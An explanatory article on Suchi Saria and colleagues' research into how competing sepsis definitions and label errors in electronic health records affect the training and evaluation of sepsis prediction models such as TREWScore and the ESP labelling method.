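# Suchi Saria's work on sepsis definitions and label quality in health records

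## Before 2019: competing definitions of sepsis and the first prediction model

Suchi Saria is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and head of Bayesian Health, a company that sells sepsis-warning software to hospitals. Katharine Henry, from the same department, was first author of the sepsis model that the two published with colleagues in 2015. They return repeatedly in their work to the question of which of a hospital's past patients had sepsis, which must be answered before any modelling.

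Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) found sepsis in 6% of the adults admitted to 409 hospitals in 2014, and 15% of those patients died before discharge.

Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, describe sepsis as a syndrome without a gold-standard test. They acknowledge that no current clinical measure captures the "dysregulated" response central to their definition. Blood cultures don't help much either. Among the sepsis patients for whom Rhee and colleagues had culture results, only 17% had a positive one. Doctors therefore infer sepsis from a suspected infection and failing organs, but both can mislead. Trauma and pancreatitis, for example,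 can provoke a similar bodily response without any infection.

To build a prediction model, developers still need a yes-or-no label for each patient. They give a computer measurements from thousands of past patients, each labeled "sepsis" or "no sepsis", and the computer adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. The developers then test the model on other patients, using the same kind of labels. Physicians would take far too long to read every chart, so developers usually write a rule that a program can apply to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of measurements, tests, treatments, notes and diagnoses. Using records to decide who had a condition is called phenotyping.

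Suppose 50 of 1,000 past patients truly had sepsis, and a rule flags 60 patients, 40 of whom are among the 50. The rule's sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 40/50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 40/60, or 67%. The rule marks 10 septic patients "no sepsis" and 20 others "sepsis", so a model trained on its output gets 30 wrong labels, known as label noise. Calculating either percentage requires a reference standard, a method that researchers accept as deciding which patients truly had sepsis.

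### What each rule demands

The oldest of the rules, Sepsis-1, comes from a 1991 consensus conference. It requires an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation, known as the SIRS criteria (for systemic inflammatory response syndrome):

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a pulse above 90
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000, or more than 10% immature cells

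A diagnosis of sepsis at this stage does not require organ dysfunction. A patient who also has organ dysfunction has "severe sepsis", and one whose blood pressure stays low despite fluids has septic shock. A second conference, in 2001, lengthened the list of signs but kept the same scheme. In EB Medicine's comparison of the definitions, Sepsis-2 is still suspected infection plus two SIRS criteria.

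Singer and colleagues dropped the SIRS criteria from their definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Many hospital patients meet two of the criteria without ever having an infection, but one in eight intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure met fewer than two. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction caused by the infection and measures it with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives up to four points each for problems with the lungs, platelets, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A rise of at least two points over the patient's baseline counts as organ dysfunction.

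In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, the data analysis behind Sepsis-3, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) identified infection by looking for antibiotics together with a culture of blood, urine or another body fluid. The culture had to follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first, and the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours if the culture came first. The researchers then looked for SOFA points from 48 hours before the earlier of the two to 24 hours after it.

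The baseline is the weak spot here. Singer and colleagues set it at zero unless doctors know of earlier organ dysfunction, but a program can detect only dysfunction recorded in the tables it reads. Seymour and colleagues mainly tested the highest score in the window, and calculated the rise in score only afterwards, at the task force's request. In *The Relationship Between Acuity of Organ Failure and Predictive Validity of Sepsis-3*, Gadrey, Clay and colleagues object that Sepsis-3 studies have not distinguished acute organ failure from chronic.

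SEP-1 has a different job. It is the measure by which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, grades hospitals' sepsis care, and it remains in use: the Quality Reporting Center's *Updated Specifications Manual* (2026), a notice to hospitals from Medicare's contractor, announces new guidance for it. Hospital staff search the chart for a clinician's note of infection ("possible pneumonia" will do), two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. A physician's own note of severe sepsis also suffices. The signs of organ dysfunction are mostly fixed cut-offs. The Institute for Clinical Excellence & Quality/Patient Safety's *CMS Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock Quick Reference* (2023) lists, among others, a systolic blood pressure below 90, lactate above 2 mmol/L, platelets below 100,000, and creatinine above 2.0 mg/dL. (Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys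 clear, so its level in the blood climbs when they fail.)

SEP-1 excludes an abnormal value only if a clinician has attributed it in writing to something other than infection, such as a chronic illness or a medication, and the wording matters. Instructors in the Quality Reporting Center's training session *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2023) discussed a patient with a bilirubin of 2.4 whose notes said it normally ran high. The value still counted as organ dysfunction because the notes did not give the number.

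The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), the counting rule of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), grew out of the criteria that Rhee and colleagues built to adapt Sepsis-3 to data most hospitals record. Infection means a blood culture plus at least four days of new antibiotics, one of them intravenous, starting within two days of the culture. (Fewer days will do if the patient dies or moves to a hospice or another hospital first.) Organ dysfunction means any one of these within two days of the culture:

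- the start of drugs that raise blood pressure, or of mechanical ventilation
- lactate of 2.0 mmol/L or more
- a doubling of creatinine, or of bilirubin to at least 2.0 mg/dL
- platelets down by half, to below 100,000

The blood values other than lactate are compared with the patient's own best result during the stay or, for infections that begin in hospital, around the time of the culture. The creatinine criterion does not apply to patients with a billing code for end-stage kidney disease.

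Sepsis can also be identified from billing codes, which hospital coders assign based on what clinicians wrote. The "explicit" method accepts only codes for severe sepsis or septic shock. The "implicit" method also accepts any code for infection together with any code for organ dysfunction.

### One patient under the rules

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man with chronic kidney disease, whose creatinine is usually 2.4 mg/dL, arrives coughing, with a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 104. His doctor writes "possible pneumonia", sends blood cultures and gives him intravenous antibiotics for five days. His creatinine is now 2.5. His blood pressure, lactate, platelets, bilirubin, oxygen and alertness are all normal.

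Under Sepsis-1 and Sepsis-2 he has sepsis, on his temperature and pulse alone.

Under Sepsis-3, whether the patient has sepsis depends on the software. A creatinine between 2.0 and 3.4 scores two SOFA points, according to CCO's summary of the score. If the program finds his old results, which also score two points, there is no rise and he does not have sepsis. If his earlier tests were done at another hospital and the program assumes a baseline of zero, the two points count as a rise and he has sepsis.

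SEP-1 counts this patient as having severe sepsis unless someone documents that a creatinine of 2.5 is normal for him or comes from his kidney disease. In August 2015 a hospital asked Medicare's contractor about a kidney patient whose creatinine was normally 2.5, and the Quality Reporting Center (2015) answered that the manual did not yet cover the point. By the following June the guidance included an exception for chronic conditions, which the Quality Reporting Center (2016) quoted in reply to another question.

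Under the ASE rule, he does not have sepsis, because his creatinine has not doubled and he has no other organ dysfunction. Under the billing-code methods, the result depends on how the coder records his case. Coding it as pneumonia and chronic kidney disease produces no explicit sepsis code, but if the coder interprets the creatinine of 2.5 as acute kidney injury, the implicit method counts the case as sepsis because the codes include an infection and an organ failure.

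Nobody made a clinical mistake in this case. The man's kidney disease is a comorbid condition, another illness that produces the same abnormal reading as sepsis. Patients like him are common, and Rhee and colleagues recorded kidney disease in 27% of their sepsis cases. Any rule that mislabels him will tend to mislabel other patients with kidney disease, so the errors will be concentrated in that group.

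### How far the rules disagree in practice

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (Yu et al., 2021) applied five methods to the same 286,759 stays of adult non-surgical patients at one hospital in St. Louis.

| Method | Share of stays flagged | Hours from admission to onset | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 4.4% | 4.6 | 24.1% |
| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 22.5% |
| Billing codes | 7.2% | – | 20.4% |
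| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 18.8% |
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 2.9 | 13.6% |

Some of this spread is expected, because Sepsis-1 counts infections without organ failure and so should find more patients, and less sick ones. The disagreement between Sepsis-3 and ASE is more worrying, because both aim at the same concept and ASE is adapted from Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 flagged 21,550 stays and ASE flagged 12,494, with only 7,763 in common, so 38% of the ASE cases were not Sepsis-3 cases and 64% of the Sepsis-3 cases were not ASE cases. The differences in onset time also matter for anyone building an early warning system. An alert five hours after admission would come before the typical onset under SEP-1 but after it under Sepsis-1.

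In intensive care, the share of admissions classified as sepsis varied even more with the criteria used. Among 11,791 admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2008 and 2012, 49.1% met Sepsis-3, 31.9% met CDC criteria, 28.6% met the implicit billing method, 11.0% met Medicare's criteria and 9.0% had an explicit sepsis code. Hospital mortality ranged from 14.5% in the Sepsis-3 group to 30.1% in the group with explicit codes.

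Hospitals also differ in how they assign billing codes. Rhee, Jentzsch and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*, compared claims with clinical criteria in 4.3 million stays at 193 US hospitals. Claims caught a median of 30% of the clinically defined cases, with a range of 5% to 54% across hospitals. Of the hospitals in the best quarter for sepsis deaths by claims, 46% fell into a worse quarter when ranked by clinical data. Coding habits also change over time. In the 2017 study, Rhee and colleagues found that sepsis rose by 10.3% a year in claims but stayed flat by clinical criteria.

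All of these figures compare one rule with another, so they cannot show which rule is right (the 30% is agreement with a clinical rule that makes errors of its own). To test the clinical rule and the codes against patients' charts, Rhee and colleagues had physicians review 510 hospitalizations without knowing how either had classified them. Measured against the physicians' judgments, the clinical rule had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 70.4%, meaning that the physicians disagreed with about three in ten of its sepsis labels. Explicit codes had a similar PPV, 75.2%, but a sensitivity of only 32.3%. The estimate of the clinical rule's sensitivity is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 53% to 92%, and the physicians were themselves applying Sepsis-3.

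### TREWScore

Saria and Henry's first sepsis model came out in August 2015, before Sepsis-3 and the ASE. In *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock* (2015), Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria tried to predict septic shock hours ahead, whereas existing alerts mostly identified patients who were already deteriorating. They used data on 16,234 patients admitted between 2001 and 2007 from MIMIC-II, a public database from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

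They built the label in layers:

- Two SIRS criteria at the same time, plus a billing code for infection or a clinical note that mentioned sepsis or septic shock, made a case of sepsis.
- A sign of organ dysfunction from the treatment guidelines of the day made it severe sepsis.
- A systolic pressure below 90 for at least half an hour, in a patient who had received adequate fluids over the past day (20 ml per kilogram, or 1,200 ml in all), made it septic shock.

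About 14% of the patients (2,291) reached the last layer. Henry and colleagues knew that the codes were a weakness, and cited evidence that hospitals under-record severe sepsis and mainly code the worst cases. They also noted that 39.3% of their shock patients died, in line with earlier reports. That death rate is some evidence that the labeled patients were very ill, but it cannot show that infection was the cause.

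The paper went beyond earlier models in how it handled treatment. When a patient with severe sepsis gets a large dose of fluid and never goes into shock, it is unclear whether the patient was never at risk or the fluid worked. Earlier models had labelled such patients negative. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) explain in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that if doctors reliably treat some group of high-risk patients, the bad outcome never appears in that group's records, and the algorithm learns to score their symptoms as harmless. If staff at another hospital then rely on the score to decide whom to treat, those patients may go untreated.

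TREWScore handles this by predicting time to shock, using a standard tool called a Cox proportional hazards model:

λ(t | X) = λ₀(t) · exp(Xβ)

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline risk of shock at time t, X is the patient's current measurements, and β is the set of weights the algorithm learns. The algorithm started with 54 candidate measurements and kept 27. If a patient with severe sepsis received at least 500 ml of fluid and never developed shock, the team counted the patient as shock-free up to the treatment and as unknown after it. If a patient received the fluid and went into shock anyway, the treatment may have delayed the onset, so without it shock would have begun sometime between the treatment and the observed onset. The team made 100 copies of the data, each with different plausible onset times drawn from that interval for these patients, then fitted a model to each copy and averaged the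 100 predictions.

This is a clear improvement on calling everyone without shock a negative, but the Cox model assumes that patients whose follow-up ends at treatment are no more likely to go into shock than untreated patients with the same measurements. That is doubtful, because doctors give fluids to patients who worry them, sometimes for reasons that are not in the measurements.

TREWScore had an AUC of 0.83 on 3,011 patients held back for testing. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who will go into shock above a random patient who won't, so guessing would give 0.5. The Modified Early Warning Score, a general bedside score, had an AUC of 0.73. At the threshold the team chose, TREWScore identified 85% of the shock patients, at a median of 28.2 hours before onset. It identified more than two-thirds of those patients before they had any sepsis-related organ dysfunction.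 A routine screening protocol identified 74% of the shock patients, with slightly more false alarms. "The critical advance our study makes is to detect these patients early enough", Saria said at the time, in Becker's Hospital Review's *New algorithm can help detect sepsis earlier*.

A third of the patients who never went into shock also crossed the threshold. With 455 shock patients and 2,556 others in the test set, that comes to about 387 correct warnings and 843 false alarms, a positive predictive value of around 31%.

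The test also left out 42 patients whose treatment had hidden the outcome, since nobody could say what the right answer was. They could not have changed the picture much. Had all 42 been shock cases that the model missed, its sensitivity would have fallen from 85% to about 78%. A larger reservation is that every patient came from one hospital, and that the study measured detection only. Henry and colleagues asked for data from other hospitals and for a prospective study of whether the score changes what doctors do. (Tests of its successor, TREWS, in working hospitals came later.)

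Dyagilev and Saria tried another way to avoid the treatment problem, by not using outcomes as labels. Experts find it hard to put a number on how sick a patient is, but easy to say which of two moments is worse. The algorithm therefore learns a severity score from such pairs, with penalties for ordering a pair wrongly and for scores that change sharply over short periods. In simulated data, the score performed better than the alternatives when treatment patterns changed. For sepsis, though, they generated the pairs automatically from the stages in a treatment guideline, so the score still depended on a written definition of sepsis.

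Researchers outside Johns Hopkins also used the 2015 labels. *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning*, a systematic review, found nine studies that used doctors' notes to detect infection or sepsis. Some identified cases by billing codes, some by a published definition and one by antibiotic use, while another used the criteria from Henry's paper. Accounting for treatment does not correct the label of the kidney patient whose creatinine was never a sign of sepsis. That requires a different labelling method, and in 2019 Henry and Saria proposed one, EHR-based sepsis phenotyping (ESP), which discounts organ dysfunction explained by other illnesses.

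## 2019: a labelling method that discounts other illnesses

In *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*, Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019) developed ESP and compared it with ASE, SEP-1 and Sepsis-3. They used the same records for both, from 233,252 adult visits to one community and two academic hospitals in Maryland between 2014 and 2018. The visits covered medical and surgical wards and the emergency department, including emergency patients who went home without being admitted.

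### How ESP reaches a label

ESP is an adaptation of ASE. Drawing on the fuller description that Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) gave in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Find a suspected infection, from the patient's symptoms and the doctors' orders.
2. Look for acute organ dysfunction within 48 hours of it, accepting a wider set of signs than ASE does.
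3. Discard any sign that another illness or a treatment explains.
4. If a sign is left, label the visit "sepsis".

ASE requires creatinine to double, which excludes most patients with chronic kidney disease but also a previously healthy patient whose creatinine rises from 0.9 to 1.7. ESP can start with more signs because it later removes those with another explanation.

ESP is also looser than ASE about infection. The 2021 study of TREWS, the alert system that succeeded TREWScore, took its sepsis labels from ESP. To be surer of those labels in one analysis, the team added a requirement much like ASE's minimum course of antibiotics. Of the 3,035 ESP cases otherwise eligible for that analysis, 2,463 met the requirement. The other 572, about a fifth, counted as sepsis under ESP but would have failed ASE's test for infection.

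ESP's logic labels the invented kidney patient correctly. His illness accounts for a creatinine of 2.5, so ESP discounts that sign, and since nothing else is abnormal, the label is "no sepsis". If his blood pressure had fallen to 82 and his lactate had risen to 3.5, those signs would have counted and he would have been labelled septic despite his kidney disease. ESP handles treatments the same way. For example, when a patient stays on a ventilator after a long operation, the operation can explain this sign of organ dysfunction without an infection.

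Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, doubt that this helps much. They describe ESP as excluding patients with confounding illnesses, and point out that a large share of sepsis patients are older people who already have such illnesses. But the 2021 description has ESP adjusting the criteria for the effects of other illnesses, which can mean discarding a sign while keeping the patient. The results also fit that reading better. ESP found 91% of the visits that the hospitals had billed as sepsis, which would be hard to do if it excluded everyone with kidney disease, who made up 27% of sepsis cases in Rhee's 2017 national study.

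Their worry still applies to a kidney patient whose only sign of sepsis is in the kidneys. For example, his creatinine might rise from 2.4 to 3.9 during a real bloodstream infection. A filter that ignores creatinine in everyone with kidney disease will mark him "no sepsis". ASE also misses him, since 3.9 is not double 2.4. A filter that compares the result with his usual level can catch him if the hospital has that level on file. So discounting other illnesses removes false cases from a group of patients but risks losing some true ones from the same group, and how good that trade-off is depends on the details of each filter.

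The filters also require data on which illnesses each patient has. In the 2021 study, the team identified chronic conditions and alternative diagnoses from billing codes, and warned that coding practices might introduce bias. If coders leave out a patient's kidney disease, for example, a filter that relies on codes cannot account for it.

### What physicians made of the flagged charts

Physicians reviewed cases that ESP had flagged and confirmed sepsis in 79% of them. Henry and colleagues also report two higher figures: 88% of the cases had either a physician's confirmation or a billing code for sepsis, and 99% had one of those or at least four days of antibiotics. Out of 100 flagged cases, then:

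- the physicians confirmed 79
- they did not confirm another 9, but the hospital had billed these as sepsis
- 11 had neither, but got at least four days of antibiotics
- 1 had none of the three

The 79% is the figure to go by. The 88% figure also counts patients as septic because of a billing code, even though a physician had read their charts and not confirmed sepsis. The 99% figure is looser still because it adds patients who received four days of antibiotics. That treatment shows that doctors were treating an infection, or thought they were, but many people with pneumonia get at least as much without the infection causing organ failure. The higher figures do suggest that few of ESP's errors are large, since most of the unconfirmed patients probably had an infection and the dispute is over whether it had injured their organs.

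In Rhee's 2017 review, physicians confirmed 70.4% of the cases flagged by the clinical rule that ASE was based on. ESP's figure was 79%, but the nine-point gap is weak evidence that ESP is better, because the physicians, the hospitals and the mix of patients all differed.

The TREWS study provides a second comparison with doctors' judgment, this time at the bedside. Each alert prompted a clinician to record whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Among the ESP cases with a response, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71%. A figure somewhat below the 79% would be expected, because clinicians answered early, sometimes before the signs had developed, while a chart reviewer can see how the stay turned out.

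### Scoring the rules against billing codes

Physicians could not review every visit, so the team compared the four rules against billing codes. "Billing code sensitivity" is the share of visits billed as sepsis that a rule flags. "Billing code predictive value" is the share of flagged visits that carry a sepsis code. Dividing sensitivity by predictive value gives the ratio of flagged visits to visits billed as sepsis. For ESP, this is 0.91 / 0.32, or about 284 flagged visits for every 100 billed as sepsis.

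| Rule | Billing code sensitivity | Billing code predictive value | Visits flagged per 100 billed cases | Of these, not billed as sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 0.91 | 0.32 | 284 | 193 |
| ASE | 0.75 | 0.29 | 259 | 184 |
| SEP-1 | about 0.91 | 0.12 | 758 | 667 |
| Sepsis-3 | about 0.91 | 0.07 | 1,300 | 1,209 |

SEP-1 flags more than two and a half times as many visits as ESP to find about the same number of billed cases, and Sepsis-3 flags more than four times as many.

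ESP's gain over ASE is in coverage. For every 100 billed cases, it flags about 26 more visits and finds 16 more of the billed cases. The two predictive values are close, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.30 to 0.34 for ESP, 0.26 to 0.31 for ASE). Counting more signs of organ dysfunction would normally lower a rule's precision, but it didn't here, which is a point in favor of the filters. The 2021 paper's statement that ESP "has shown increased sensitivity and precision compared to alternatives" combines two results. ESP's sensitivity is higher than ASE's, and its precision is clearly higher than that of SEP-1 and Sepsis-3.

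The 2019 abstract also says that ESP produced nearly half as many false positives as SEP-1 and Sepsis-3. That can't refer to the number of flagged visits without a billing code, because ESP had 71% fewer of those than SEP-1 and 84% fewer than Sepsis-3. The claim also doesn't match the share of flagged visits without a code, which is 68% for ESP, 88% for SEP-1 and 93% for Sepsis-3. The authors must have meant something else by a false positive, perhaps a flagged visit with no code and no other evidence of sepsis, but the abstract doesn't define the term.

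### How good a yardstick the codes are

ESP's predictive value against sepsis codes was only 0.32, even though physicians confirmed 79% of its cases, because hospitals leave most sepsis uncoded. If the reviewed charts were typical of everything ESP flagged, about 32 in every 100 flagged cases had a sepsis code. Physicians did not confirm nine of those 32, which leaves 23 both coded and confirmed, and 56 confirmed without any code. On this estimate, hospitals coded only 29% of the confirmed cases, close to the 32% sensitivity of explicit sepsis codes in Rhee's 2017 chart review. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection* cites a similar gap from another study, in which 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis by record review but only 1.0% by diagnosis codes.

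This limits how high the scores can go. If hospitals code about 30% of true cases, a rule that flagged every septic patient and nobody else would have a billing code predictive value of about 0.30. ESP and ASE already score about that. The measure can show that Sepsis-3 flags far too many people in these hospitals, but not whether ESP or ASE is more precise.

Sensitivity measured against billing codes probably overstates how well all the rules detect sepsis. Coders mainly record the worst cases, as Henry and Saria had noted in 2015, and patients in shock are the easiest for any rule to find. Finding 91% of the coded cases is therefore little evidence that a rule also finds the milder, uncoded cases, which are the majority.

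Rhee and colleagues also found that coding habits differ widely between hospitals, and this study included only three. A change in one Maryland hospital's coding habits could shift every predictive value in the table, but it would affect the ranking of the four rules less, since the same codes apply to all of them.

### Would the gap be as wide elsewhere?

SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 did much worse in Maryland than results from other hospitals would suggest. In the Maryland figures above, Sepsis-3 flagged about five times as many visits as ASE, and SEP-1 about three times as many. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria*, the St. Louis study, found ratios of only 1.7 for Sepsis-3 and 1.1 for SEP-1.

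The two studies' results most likely differ because they covered different patients. The St. Louis study covered admitted, non-surgical patients. The Maryland study also included emergency patients who went home and surgical patients, who often get antibiotics as a precaution and have abnormal readings from the operation itself. A patient with a culture, a dose of antibiotics and one abnormal blood test in the emergency department can meet Sepsis-3 or SEP-1 within hours. ASE requires four days of antibiotics, which excludes nearly everyone who goes home that day. The two teams may also have translated the written definitions into code differently, for instance by making different assumptions about a patient's baseline.

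The Maryland comparison is still fair, because an alert system that runs in emergency departments needs labels for these patients. ESP labelled them far better than Sepsis-3 did, but a hospital that wanted labels only for admitted medical patients should expect a smaller benefit.

The authors also report higher mortality among ESP's cases, but this is less useful as evidence. It shows that ESP picks out sicker patients than SEP-1 or Sepsis-3, and a stricter rule tends to do that whether or not the patients have sepsis. In St. Louis, too, the death rate rose steadily as the share of patients flagged fell.

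### The cases ESP misses

A review of flagged charts can show how many flags are wrong, but not how many septic patients the rule missed, because those patients' charts weren't reviewed. Measuring sensitivity in the ordinary sense, against physicians' judgment, would have required reviewing a sample of unflagged visits as well.

The TREWS study gives a rough idea of what such a sample might show. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis after 10,644 alerts. Of those patients, 5,388 had an ESP label for sepsis and 5,256, almost half, did not.

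Many of these clinicians may have been wrong. They had just seen an alert suggesting sepsis, and some doctors still use the word for an infection with fever and a fast pulse. In other patients, early treatment may have prevented the organ dysfunction that ESP looks for, a problem Henry and Saria had also faced with TREWScore. Still, 5,256 is large next to the 9,805 patients whom ESP labelled as septic over the same period. If 79% of those labels were right, as in the 2019 review, ESP found about 7,750 true cases. Its sensitivity would then be at most about 75% if half of the 5,256 were also true cases, or about 85% if a quarter were.

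ESP also depends on someone having suspected an infection. If no one does, the patient gets no cultures or antibiotics, and the rule has little data to identify sepsis from. ASE and Sepsis-3 have the same limitation. This is a problem when the labels are used for an early warning system, which would be most valuable for patients nobody was worried about.

Henry and colleagues conceded several of these points in 2021. They wrote that there is no consensus on how to identify sepsis in past records, and that some of their ESP cases might have had a non-infectious condition that mimics sepsis. They defended ESP as the most reliable option available and said they had required a longer antibiotic course where a wrong label would do the most damage. They also acknowledged that their five hospitals belonged to one health system, but replied that the patients were numerous and diverse and came from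 both academic and community hospitals. This helps with differences between patients, but less with habits that hospitals in one system may share, such as how staff order cultures or record chronic illness.

By then Henry and Saria were entitled to a share of revenue under a license agreement between Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health, and Saria held equity in the company. The measured accuracy of the company's product depended on ESP labels, so an outside check on the method would be more convincing than another from the same group.

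### Evidence from outside the group

Chaganti and colleagues do not report such a check of ESP itself, but they do test its premise that ordinary illness causes Sepsis-3 to mislabel patients. Three of the five authors work for Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company, and the data came from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They applied Sepsis-3 and ASE to 96,992 patients admitted through the emergency department. Sepsis-3 labelled 10,175 of them septic, and 4,867 of those (47.8%) were not ASE cases.

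The researchers then compared the billing codes of patients who met only one rule with those of patients who met both. Infections and acute organ failure were more common among patients who met both. Patients who met only Sepsis-3 more often had underlying kidney or liver disease, clotting disorders or bleeding, all of which can raise a SOFA score without any infection. This pattern would be expected if Henry and Saria were right, and it was found at a different hospital by a team with no stake in ESP.

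The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers used only each patient's first admission. They also assumed a baseline SOFA score of zero unless they had other information, which probably inflated the effect. ASE is not a gold standard, and it must have missed some septic patients among the 4,867.

Chaganti and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Litell and colleagues, which found that most emergency patients who met sepsis criteria had no sepsis diagnosis at discharge. This too supports the view that automated criteria label too many patients as having sepsis, though a discharge diagnosis, like a billing code, can be missing because nobody recorded it.

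The Boston researchers left 11,645 patients out of training because they could not decide whether to label them negative. These patients did not qualify as Sepsis-3 cases under the study's rules but had a sepsis code or a positive culture. They outnumbered the patients labelled septic under Sepsis-3.

The team trained one model on each set of labels for the remaining patients, using blood tests and vital signs from the first 24 hours. Each model had an AUC of 0.88 against its own labels, but the two relied on different measurements. Creatinine and platelets, which are both used to calculate the SOFA score, were among the three most influential inputs to the Sepsis-3 model. The ASE model depended most on calcium, glucose and bicarbonate.

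A combined model reached 0.90 against labels drawn from both definitions. Some of that improvement may come from an easier test, because a patient who meets both definitions is likely to be a clearer case. Even when the researchers tested only on patients whose two labels agreed, the combined model performed worse for those with chronic illness. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly cleared, was 80% overall but between 47% and 70% in the groups with confounding conditions. Among patients with underlying kidney disease, only 22.9% of its warnings were correct.

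## 2020 to 2025: how wrong labels mislead training and testing

In a 2020 article in Critical Care Medicine, *Too Many Definitions of Sepsis*, Saria and Henry ask whether machine learning on health records can identify sepsis more accurately and bring consensus. A model can sometimes be more accurate than the rule that labeled its training data, even though that rule is usually one of the competing definitions. This depends on whether the rule's mistakes are scattered among all patients or concentrated in certain groups.

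### Labels and reliability

In *Tutorial*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) take the idea of reliability from engineering, where it means that a system performs as intended within specified limits. They list four sources of failure in machine learning: bad or inadequate data, differences between training and deployment settings, errors in the model itself, and poor reporting. By "bad" data they mean data that lack the information needed for the task. Their checklist therefore starts with whether developers can answer the question with the available data.

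The tutorial's argument extends easily to sepsis and wrong labels, though it mentions neither. Hospital records that can't be used to distinguish sepsis from chronic kidney disease are bad data in the tutorial's sense. If two hospitals order cultures or assign codes differently, the same labeling rule produces labels with different meanings at each, which is a difference in setting.

The tutorial's remedies are weaker against wrong labels. Saria and Subbaswamy recommend measuring performance separately in important groups of patients, because a good average can hide poor results in one group. But if many kidney patients are wrongly labeled septic, a model that makes the same mistake will score well in that group too. They also describe a check on individual predictions, based partly on whether the model was accurate for similar patients in the training data. A model that has learned the wrong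 labels will also pass this check. Either check can catch the problem only if someone supplies correct labels for at least some patients.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

Let r be a patient's true risk of sepsis. Let a be the chance that the rule labels a patient without sepsis "sepsis", and b the chance that it labels a patient with sepsis "no sepsis". A patient can get a "sepsis" label by having sepsis and being correctly labelled, which has probability r(1 − b), or by not having it and being mislabelled, which has probability (1 − r)a. Adding the two gives

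P(label is "sepsis") = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a = (1 − a − b)r + a

Given enough data, a flexible model's output approaches this number instead of r.

Suppose first that the error rates are the same for everyone, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. A patient with a true risk of 5% gets a score of about 0.09, and one with a true risk of 25% gets about 0.26. Both scores are too high, but their order is right, and it stays right for every pair of patients as long as a + b is less than 1. The model can be more accurate than its labels, because the rule's random mistakes average out over many similar patients. But the mistakes also shrink the differences between patients' scores to 1 − a − b times their true size, so developers need more data to detect them.

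Now suppose the rule often mistakes kidney disease for sepsis, so that a is 0.30 in kidney patients and 0.02 in everyone else, while b is 0.10 in both groups. A kidney patient with a true risk of 5% gets a score of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.33. A patient with healthy kidneys and a true risk of 25% gets 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.24. The model ranks the kidney patient higher despite the lower true risk, and the other patient would need a true risk above 35% to rank first. More data labeled by the same rule would only reinforce the wrong order.

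These rates are invented, but the Sepsis-3 and ASE models that Chaganti and colleagues trained in Boston provide a real comparison. Across all test patients whose two labels agreed, specificity was similar, at 80.2% for the Sepsis-3 model and 82.4% for the ASE model. Among patients with kidney disease, it was 46.0% and 60.3%. The Sepsis-3 model also found more of the kidney patients with sepsis (89.6% against 84.2%), so it seems to have given kidney patients higher scores whether or not they were septic, as the formula predicts when a is high in one group. The two training sets also contained somewhat different patients, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

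ESP is meant to lower a in patients with other illnesses, but if its filters discard too much, the model can score these patients too low. Suppose a filter lowers a in kidney patients from 0.30 to 0.02, but raises b from 0.10 to 0.40 because it discards some real kidney failure. By the formula, a kidney patient with a 5% risk now scores 0.05, which is correct. But a kidney patient with a 25% risk scores only 0.17, compared with 0.24 for other patients at the same risk. The model would then be slower to warn about kidney patients who were becoming septic.

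### What wrong labels do to a test

Even a perfect model can look bad when the labels used to grade it are wrong. For example, if 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, a labelling rule with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly labels 270 of them. It also labels 5% of the other 9,700 patients as septic, so 485 of the 755 patients it labels septic don't have sepsis.

A perfect model flags exactly the 300 septic patients. Only 270 of them are among the 755 labelled cases, so its measured sensitivity is 270/755, or 36%. A second model that copies the labelling rule flags all 755 and scores 100%, although 64% of its flags are wrong. A developer who chooses between them by test result will pick the second model.

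The distortion is this large because sepsis is uncommon, so a small error rate among the many patients without it produces more false cases than true ones. If the rule's specificity were 99%, it would produce 97 false cases instead of 485, and the perfect model's measured sensitivity would be 74%.

A perfect model's measured sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels it is tested against. Physicians confirmed 79% of the ESP cases they reviewed, so if those charts were typical, a perfect model tested against ESP labels would appear to find 79% of cases. A model could score higher only by reproducing some of ESP's mistakes.

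### The same model under different definitions

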